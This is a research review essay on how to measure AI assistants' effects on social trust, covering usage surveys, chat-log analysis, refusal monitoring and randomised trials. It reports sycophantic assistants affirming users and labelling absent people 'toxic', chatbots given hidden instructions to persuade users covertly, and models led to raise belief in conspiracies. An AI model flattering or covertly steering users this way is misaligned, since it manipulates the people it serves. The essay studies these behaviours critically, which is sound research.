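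Greater certainty isn't always reinforcement, either. A person who suspects that a medicine is safe during pregnancy, and learns from an assistant that it is, becomes more certain for a good reason. So does a person who gives up a false belief and becomes confident of the truth. Researchers would need to know what people believed before and after, and whether it was true, to distinguish these cases from those in which a sycophantic assistant approved a mistake.

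CIP's participants may also not resemble the public. About 67% of them use AI for emotional support at least once a month, compared with one in ten American adults in Pew's 2026 survey. The countries and the wording differ, but such a wide gap suggests that many of CIP's participants are unusually enthusiastic users of AI, who may be the most inclined to say that it has helped them make up their minds.

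CIP's most quoted finding, that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, compares two levels of trust at one time. The same figure would appear if chatbots had eroded trust in politicians, if people had distrusted politicians all along, or if chatbots had raised trust in politicians from an even lower level. Jackson writes in *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* that the repeated questions are meant to make social change visible while it happens, and they can do this if the sampling stays constant. Attributing any of the change to AI also requires records of who used which assistants, how much and for what.

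## Measuring who is exposed to AI assistants, and to what

Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure to AI, which is a person's own deliberate use, from ambient exposure, which reaches people whether they choose it or not, through search results, news feeds, institutions and other people's use. They took the terms from air pollution research, where ambient exposure is the pollution in the air that a whole city shares and personal exposure is the amount that each resident breathes in. Unlike pollution, AI can be good for people, and someone might benefit from moderate use but suffer from heavy use. A study that records only whether people use AI would miss that pattern.

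In this framework, personal exposure has five dimensions. Access means having the devices, connection and skills to use AI. Tools are the AI systems a person uses and the channels they use to reach them. Intensity covers how often and how long people use AI, and whether their use is growing. Purpose is what people use AI for, such as homework, health advice or emotional support. Dependency is how much people rely on AI and how acceptable their social circle finds this.

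Suppose two people each use ChatGPT for half an hour a day, one to correct spreadsheet formulas and the other to ask what her sister meant by a text message. Both have the same access and use the same tool for the same amount of time, but the second person's use seems far more likely to change how she sees other people. How often people use AI also varies with education. In a NORC survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of people without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

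### Why people who never use AI are still exposed

Parikh and colleagues give the example of a patient who reads a newspaper and uses no AI, but whose doctor relies on diagnostic algorithms. The same patient may have a neighbour who passes on ChatGPT's opinion of the mayor. A comparison between users and non-users would count this patient as unexposed. It would also miss any effect that both groups share, as would a trial whose two groups live in the same society.

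Ambient exposure is hard to measure because people often don't know about it. Someone whose insurer rejects a claim seldom learns whether an algorithm made the decision, so a survey question about it would mostly collect guesses. Researchers would have to ask the institutions which decisions and letters involve AI, and since when. Comparing cities works less well than it does for pollution, because a single model update can reach people in many cities at once. Comparing institutions is more promising, since one hospital may adopt an AI system years before another.

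### What people report and what their browsers record

Surveys are the main source of data on personal exposure that covers people who use no AI as well as those who do. They estimate the share of the population that uses assistants, by age, education or purpose. The estimates depend heavily on the question asked. Pew found in February 2026 that 49% of American adults use chatbots. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, a survey of 1,051 adults in December 2025, found that 52% had used AI assistants for work or study, and NORC found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Estimates of use for news differ much more. Pew's figure was 13%, but *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally. That poll asked about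 AI in general and counted occasional use, which probably explains much of the difference.

People also forget how often they used something, and they may not recognise an AI summary in their search results as AI. Some use AI to answer the survey itself. In the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), respondents suspected of this took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but discarding the fastest responses, a common quality check, would not have removed these people. They are also likely to be regular AI users, so excluding them could make a survey underestimate use.

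The University of South Carolina's AI Exposure Index measures optimism about AI, despite its name. It averages answers about whether AI use is acceptable, whether AI benefits society and democracy, whether respondents trust AI-generated journalism, and how little they worry about AI's risks. It places 44.9% of Americans in its "AI-exposed" category, but somebody could score highly without using an assistant. Optimism may be worth tracking, but using the index to explain trust in the news media would be circular, because some of its questions are about journalism.

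Browser panels measure use without relying on people's memory. Volunteers install software that records the web addresses they visit, and researchers can follow the same households for months or years. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used such records from Comscore. The share of American households that had ever used ChatGPT rose from 9.3% in late 2023 to 16.3% in late 2024, and ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose from 0.14% to 0.40%. If the households that had tried ChatGPT browsed about as much as the rest, they spent roughly 0.40% / 0.163 = 2.5% of their browsing time on it in late 2024.

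Pew's surveys put chatbot use at 33% of adults in 2024, twice the panel's figure, even though a household counts in the panel if only one member is a user. The panel covers only ChatGPT, and browsing records miss what people do in phone apps or on office computers. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which followed 45,386 households on desktop computers, also had to separate users' actions from background traffic, because one conversation can generate many network requests. App panels capture some of the missing phone use by logging which apps people open. Neither kind of panel normally shows what the conversations were about.

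The main advantage of a panel is that it can begin before a household adopts ChatGPT. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* found that the websites households had visited before ChatGPT existed predicted much of the variation in adoption, so users already differed from non-users. A panel that also measured trust from the start could show whether future users were more or less trusting than non-users before they had an assistant.

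Researchers can learn what people discuss with AI assistants by asking them to download and donate their chat histories. This provides full transcripts, and if donors also answer a survey, researchers can link their conversations to their trust in neighbours or courts. Laws that give people a right to their own data make this easier. But donation is voluntary, and people who have told a chatbot about a divorce or a debt may refuse or delete those chats first. So the conversations that matter most for trust between people are among the most likely to be missing.

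Public collections of chats have a similar weakness. The widely used WildChat consists of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), WildChat contains more casual and creative use than ordinary Claude traffic.

### How developers analyse conversations without reading them

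Developers have the most complete records of use, but these contain medical worries, family quarrels and trade secrets. Anthropic built a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to extract general patterns without letting researchers read conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers choose a type of conversation and a period, and write a fixed set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?" The system draws a random sample.
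2. Claude answers each question for every conversation in the sample.
3. Software tallies the multiple-choice and numerical answers. It groups open-ended answers by similarity of meaning.
4. Claude writes a name and a short description for each group, leaving out identifying details.
5. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers receive the descriptions and the counts.

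Someone studying trust could ask whether the user describes a conflict with another person, and whether Claude attributes bad motives to that person. The output would be a percentage and descriptions of typical cases. Chatterji and colleagues took a related approach to about 1.1 million conversations in OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Software removed personal details and language models sorted the messages into categories, so the researchers did not have to read them. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages.

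In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to check. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there failed on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably misled the model.

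Claude will also give an answer when a conversation offers no basis for one. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, the model is asked about users' attitudes to running and might answer that a person who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. If the question is what went wrong in each conversation, and "nothing" is not an option, the results will greatly exaggerate how often things go wrong. The instructions for naming groups add to the exaggeration because they slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

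The privacy protection seems to work. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. But part of that protection comes from drawing a new random sample for each study, so researchers cannot follow anyone over time. For example, they can count the conversations in which Claude calls a user's manager toxic but cannot find out whether those users trusted their colleagues less a month later.

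### What Anthropic's study of disempowerment measured

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that might harm users' judgement. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince the resident that the forest is scrubland, press them to put the economy before nature, or draft a public comment that does not express their view. Losing a skill or deferring to someone else's advice does not by itself count as disempowerment.

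A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. It rates the potential for reality distortion as severe if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion. The potential for value judgement distortion is severe if a user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude, and the potential for action distortion is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The team also looked for conditions that might make users easier to influence, such as emotional attachment to Claude or a personal crisis.

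The sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed those with no apparent relevance, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three severe types, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with below 1% of those about software development.

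The study also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted it. In 0.048% of conversations, it found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that they had taken actions they regretted or that were similarly misaligned. Sharma and colleagues say these are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

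The potential distortions were most often about other people's thoughts and motives, which is the finding most relevant to research on trust. In some conversations, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the story. Such a judgment could damage a relationship, though it may sometimes have been right, and the transcript alone isn't enough to tell.

The rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test when there are only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating for all conversations except those that humans rated severe. Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to false alarms. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe (a hypothetical rate), false alarms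 would amount to 0.05% of conversations, most of the 0.076% reported. The initial screening caused errors in the other direction by missing about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The people who gave feedback may have changed, so the increase does not show that Claude became more harmful. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-ups before its sycophantic update.

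### Why shares of conversations mislead

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported an analysis of 250,000 conversations. Its percentages are shares of conversations, which are easily mistaken for shares of people. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations in a sample of that size. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) gives the sampling period as 21 to 27 September and notes that 0.01% was the top of the confidence interval.

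The share of Claude conversations about the elections does not establish the share of users who consulted it about them. Suppose 1,000 people have 20 conversations each in a week, and 102 of the 20,000 conversations (0.51%) concern elections. If 102 people each had one of these conversations, about 10% of users consulted the assistant about elections. If six people had all of them, only 0.6% did. These two cases have very different implications for trust in elections. The distinction also explains how so small a share of conversations can be consistent with a poll, cited by Metaxa and Engler, in which 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics at least rarely.

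Estimates of exposure also depend on when conversations are sampled. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, about ten times the September share. People were much more likely to want help choosing in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. An average from a quiet week would therefore understate exposure around an election, particularly in contests where voters have few other sources of information.

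The measured share also depends on the rule for what counts as political. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, used aggregate data that Anthropic published for April and May. Politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of American conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Most of the gap between this figure and 5.75% probably comes from counting only the main subject, since a conversation about a school essay or a benefit claim can also touch on policy. The 0.5% is close to the 0.51% for elections only by coincidence.

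The share of conversations with a given problem also depends on what else people use an assistant for. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of Claude conversations, about 40% of which are about software development. If none of the severe cases were in software conversations, the rate in all other conversations would be 0.076% / 0.6, or about 0.13%. If programmers then doubled their use, the overall rate would fall even though the number of severe cases stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, but this assumes that its users and their topics resemble Claude's.

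Logs also exclude people who don't use the service. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's effects from platform data to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. A developer could report how often users discuss loneliness, for instance, but without a comparable figure for non-users, nobody could tell whether lonely people are drawn to the assistant or become lonely by using it. Even describing exposure across the whole population requires a survey of how many people use each assistant, how many use several, and how many use none.

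Comparisons over time can avoid some of these problems. In the Free Systems analysis, the share of political conversations rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% in eight states that held primary elections in May, but barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Any nationwide shift in other uses of Claude would have affected both groups, so the primaries probably caused the increase. The comparison doesn't show whether the additional answers changed anyone's vote or trust.

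### Recording what assistants tell people

Transcripts belong to users and developers, so outside researchers often ask the questions themselves. In an output audit, they put the same controlled questions to an assistant repeatedly and record the answers. Metaxa and Engler argue that this has to happen continuously, because nobody can recover the answers later. They give four reasons:

- Assistants are dynamic. Their answers vary by chance, and developers change models and hidden instructions, sometimes without announcing it.
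- The answers are ephemeral. An AI summary above a list of search results disappears when the user closes the page.
- Models are embedded in larger products, where filters and search tools also affect the answer.
- Answers are increasingly personalised, since many assistants now remember facts about their users.

A researcher in 2028 who wanted to know what ChatGPT told people about voting in October 2026 would need answers that someone had collected and saved at the time. Even with a copy of the old model, the researcher could not reliably reproduce those answers without that month's instructions and search results, and each user's stored memories.

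Metaxa helped build AI Watchman, a system that keeps such a record, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. About every two weeks, the system prompts models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each article, and records which requests they refuse. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is more likely to be due to the subject than to offensive language.

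In the summer of 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused about 31% of articles on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, as Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication. OpenAI had not announced a policy change on abortion, and Dai and colleagues can only speculate about the cause.

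These jumps involve few articles, because the team selected about ten for each topic. The rise for Israel represents around four articles, and the abortion figure comes from two. To check whether chance had produced the abortion result, the researchers sent some of the requests 100 times each to GPT-4.1, which had shown a similar increase. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular monitoring had recorded no refusal for that article. A single request per round can therefore miss a refusal that most users would get.

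Refusing to repeat a long article also differs from refusing to answer a question about abortion. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned the length of the text, although it repeated hundreds of other very long articles. The system queries the models through their APIs, so it can only approximate what a ChatGPT user would see. It does not test how an assistant responds when it has information about its user, for example that they are a devout Catholic or a medical student. A monitor for trust would need different questions, such as whether an election was fair or whether a neighbour's odd behaviour is a reason for suspicion, and would need to score the content of the answers as well as refusals.

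Even a perfect audit would record only what an assistant says, not how its answers affect people. AI Watchman can date the change in GPT-5's treatment of abortion, but it does not record how many people asked about it that week. Some people who were refused an answer may have quickly found the information through a search engine, while others may have concluded that OpenAI was hiding something. To measure the effect of the answers, researchers have to compare people who received them with similar people who did not.

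## Trials that assign people to use an assistant

The most direct way to make such a comparison is to randomly assign people to an assistant, or to different versions of one. In most of these trials, participants answer questions in an online survey, chat with the assistant once for a few minutes, and then answer the same questions again. These trials are cheap and clearly show what effect a conversation can have, but not how often people would have that conversation without being paid.

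### Chatbots compared with web search

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether chatbots misinform people who look up political issues. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in Britain. In the first, 1,147 people each researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Before and after their research, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics.

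The chatbot and the search engine left people better informed by almost the same amount. On the scale of the team's statistical model, doing research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. The chatbot's gain differed from the search engine's by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so the chatbot may have taught people anywhere from about a third less than the search engine to about half more. Luettgau and colleagues find it reassuring that this interval covers the whole range of differences they had defined in advance as negligible. To show equivalence, however, the interval would have to fit inside that range, and it extends beyond it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large loss of knowledge, but weaker evidence that there is no difference at all.

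The team also measured trust using statements about institutions, experts, the media and technology. Researching a topic hardly changed the answers, and the chatbot and search groups barely differed (0.026, interval −0.08 to 0.14). This is unsurprising, since twenty minutes of reading about immigration gives a person few reasons to think differently about scientists or courts.

The team measured extremism by counting how often participants crossed the midpoint of the scale on a political opinion, and again found no difference between the tools. But a shift from slight to strong agreement doesn't cross the midpoint, so the measure excludes what most people would call becoming more extreme.

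After their research, participants agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, whichever tool they had used. If the comparison group had done no research, this shift would have looked like an effect of using a chatbot.

In a second trial, 1,711 people used either ordinary GPT-4o, a version instructed to support whatever they already believed, or a version instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Knowledge improved about equally in all three groups. The random choice of side may partly explain the third group's result, because it means the model pushes some people towards the truth and others away from it, and these effects can cancel out in an average.

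The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated, but notes that models change with every release. Repeating the trial would also be harder now, because the comparison group would see AI summaries in its search results. The main finding fits with Macdonald (2026), which describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 young voters without a party used a chatbot that gives voting advice. They learned a lot but were no more likely to take up a party.

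### How far a chatbot can move opinions when it tries

Other researchers have told chatbots to change people's minds and measured how far they succeeded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Models told only to be persuasive moved the average answer by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with a control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. These figures are average shifts on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

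A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point of persuasion on average. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

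A year later, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length, which again suggests that the AI's advantage lies in the amount of information it provides. AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at winning real donations to Save the Children.

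Chatbots can also shift preferences between candidates in real elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that supporters of Donald Trump moved almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and that opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. About a third of the shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost.

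These trials show that a chatbot given a goal can change people's minds within ten minutes, but none had social trust or cohesion as its main outcome. Whether such a chatbot strengthens or weakens a society's cohesion depends partly on its goal.

### Conversations that correct beliefs or soften hostility

Conspiracy theories usually accuse an institution or group, so talking people out of false ones may restore trust that the accused deserve. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it, while a comparison group chatted about something unrelated. The researchers' corrected figures from September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers, show that belief in the theory fell by about 20%.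 The effect was still present two months later, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

Later trials support this finding. Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg maintain a living review, which they update as new trials appear. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the review's November 2026 release for a pooled estimate from nine trials. On average, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD, which is a large effect for a few minutes of text.

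In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the conversations work by removing possible causes one at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. They suggest that a person with the same evidence at hand might do as well.

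*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same kind of dialogue can also raise belief in a conspiracy theory, although telling the model to be accurate weakens the effect. Whether an assistant that argues from evidence raises or lowers trust therefore depends on its instructions and its accuracy.

False beliefs about elections bear directly on trust in an institution. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations in which an AI checked these claims reduced participants' confidence in them, compared with an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the firmest believers, though they also had the most room to change. Someone can doubt one fraud claim and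 still distrust elections, so a trial would have to measure both.

Researchers have also used chatbots to reduce hostility between political camps. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue with a chatbot playing a party supporter. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot supported the participant's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant. They measured affective polarisation, the gap in warmth towards the two sides, which averaged 47.5 points at the start.

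The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other was 5.3 points smaller among those who talked to an opponent who agreed with them than among those who talked to an agreeing member of their own party, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other side. It was 3.1 points smaller among those who talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them, but mostly because they liked their own side less. Whether that makes a society more cohesive is debatable, and measuring only the gap would not distinguish the two results. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from these two kinds of conversation and how much from the one with an agreeing member of their own party, which may have hardened people. After a month the differences in warmth had disappeared.

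Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran a trial with 811 Americans in which GPT-4o spent six minutes urging people towards the middle option on American support for Ukraine. This reduced polarisation of opinion by about 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted a month later. But Walter had instructed the comparison chatbot to make participants feel validated and more confident in their views, so some of the difference may come from views hardening in the comparison group. The middle option was also the current policy, which is not necessarily the wisest one.

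Walter's second trial involved 838 people and focused on immigration. AI, human persuaders with a cash incentive, and a static text all moved people about 10 points towards the middle. People enjoyed the AI conversation more, and it made them see their opponents as morally more similar to themselves. It did not make them more generous when dividing a dollar with someone who disagreed with them.

### Eight weeks with an assistant that argued covertly

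In all these trials, the person is already discussing the chosen topic from the start. Velez and colleagues asked what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes and somebody has secretly told it to persuade them. Survey experiments might exaggerate the danger, because real users seldom raise politics, or understate it, because people may trust a familiar assistant more and hear its arguments repeatedly.

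The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone version, much like the commercial ones, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, when a conversation offered a natural opening.
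- A control group of 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
- Another 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, and at the end had one open conversation in which a chatbot argued against their view.

This went on for eight weeks, until late September 2026. Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it and because it connects naturally with work, money and AI. They measured support with three questions on five-point scales, and counted movement towards the side the assistant had argued for.

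| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD (95% interval −0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
| On the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in an imagined vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 per conversation | 212 |
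| Users' sense that it was trying to persuade them | up 0.13 SD | up 1.55 SD |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. The covert effect is statistically significant by the preregistered one-sided test, but its interval just touches zero. The seven weekly surveys during the trial showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

### Delivery and acceptance

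A persuasive message works only if it reaches people and they accept it. Velez and colleagues' data allow a rough split of the result into reach and acceptance.

Many people in the covert group did not receive the intended treatment. After five weeks, only a third had had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. The researchers then added a lead story about the economy to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had such a conversation, though the assistant did not always argue for the assigned side. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share who had encountered an argument for that side at least once.

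The effect of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people whom no argument reached. If the hidden instruction had no effect on the people it never reached, the whole effect must come from the others. The average effect among those reached is then

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

Velez and colleagues, using unrounded figures, estimate an effect of 0.068 SD among the people reached. If delivery were the only problem, those people would have moved as far as those in the open conversation, by 0.36 SD, and the average over the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. The tenfold gap between the two methods is therefore the product of a factor of about two for delivery (1 / 0.51) and a factor of about five for acceptance (0.36 / 0.068).

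One reason for the low acceptance may be that a passing remark is a weak message. The chatbot wrote about four times as many words on basic income in the open conversation. Another reason may be that the effects had time to fade, because the open conversation took place minutes before the final questions, while a covert remark might have come weeks earlier. To check this, the researchers looked at people who had given the assistant an opportunity to make a remark within a day of the final survey. The estimated effect on those reached in this subgroup was 0.14 SD, twice as large as in the full sample but still only two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This figure is only suggestive because people were not randomly assigned to the subgroup.

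Having more persuasive conversations did not clearly shift people's attitudes further. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would give the assistant. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no further. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and a trial of this size could easily miss a difference that small.

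In a separate survey experiment, the two models behind the assistant moved people's views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in one open conversation, so weak models do not explain the result. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers made sure that the topic came up by paying people to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of the participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health, and for the rest it had an instruction to be balanced. The slanted version had a moderate effect on attitudes of 0.17 SD, which fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

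Some users noticed the persuasion. People with the covertly persuasive assistant found it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group found theirs, and they were about 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Yet they trusted their assistant as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. A company that tried this might eventually lose users, but the trial was too short to show whether people would leave.

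Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion was probably easier in their study than it would be in real life, because they picked an issue on which attitudes should move easily, paid people to talk to the assistant, and steered conversations towards economics. They would expect even smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a prominent election. They also note that other features may have made persuasion harder. Their instruction was deliberately restrained, they did not train the models to be persuasive, and participants had known the assistant for only four weeks. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material. The researchers dropped a planned follow-up survey after seeing how small the effect was, so nobody knows whether it lasted. They add that an effect of this size could still matter in a close election.

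The volunteers also differed from the electorate as a whole. The researchers invited almost five million voters, and those who took part were more often Democrats and voted more regularly. People so interested in politics may be harder to persuade than most.

An assistant's effect on how its users regard their neighbours likewise depends on how often the subject comes up and how much the answers then matter. A survey experiment measures only how much the answers matter, and does so under conditions that favour an effect. Politics comes up in only a small share of real conversations, so multiplying a survey experiment's result by the number of chatbot users would greatly exaggerate the effect on the public. Personal advice may be different, because the user raises the subject and wants an answer.

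### Weeks of advice from a flattering assistant

Sycophancy could affect cohesion more directly than political persuasion does, because many of the conversations in which it occurs are about friends, partners and relatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans. The studies compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which affirmed the user's views, with a neutral version, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies also included a version that challenged the user.

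The first two studies found that people look mainly to those close to them for understanding and validation, and that the sycophantic chatbot supplied more of both than the neutral one. In the third, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

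The fourth study lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants either had no AI task or held twelve conversations with one of the three chatbots about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the usual measures, the most worrying result was lower satisfaction with real-world social contact, which averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. People who used the sycophantic chatbot also became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

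However, they did not spend less time with other people, feel significantly less understood by them, or become less willing to admit that they might be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that participants' perceptions changed but their behaviour did not. They argue that the chatbot made people feel almost as understood as their friends did, which made the friends seem less satisfying. The participants' answers fit this explanation, but the trial did not randomly assign how understood each person felt, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself.

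Alternatively, a flattering chatbot might set its users against the people they complain about. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found conversations in which Claude called someone "toxic" after hearing one side of a story. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this possibility in another experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did. This is somewhat reassuring, although repeated conversations might have a different effect. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. The two results do not strictly conflict, because someone can refuse to accept a share of the blame without assigning more of it to the other person.

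The difference in satisfaction is between users of two chatbots. The team tracked social satisfaction in the weeks between the first and last surveys, when the people with no AI task weren't surveyed, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic version made people less satisfied or the neutral version made them more satisfied. The team also had a second model remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies, because language models tend to flatter by default. Ordinary assistants are probably more sycophantic than the neutral version but less than the sycophantic one. If so, switching from an ordinary assistant to a neutral one would have a smaller effect than 0.20 SD.

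Users may not welcome such a switch. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

The evidence on how sycophancy affects political opinions is mixed. Luettgau and colleagues found that a chatbot instructed to agree with its users changed their beliefs no more than an ordinary one did, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme. The difference in measurement may explain part of this, since counting people who cross the midpoint misses those who become surer of the side they were already on.

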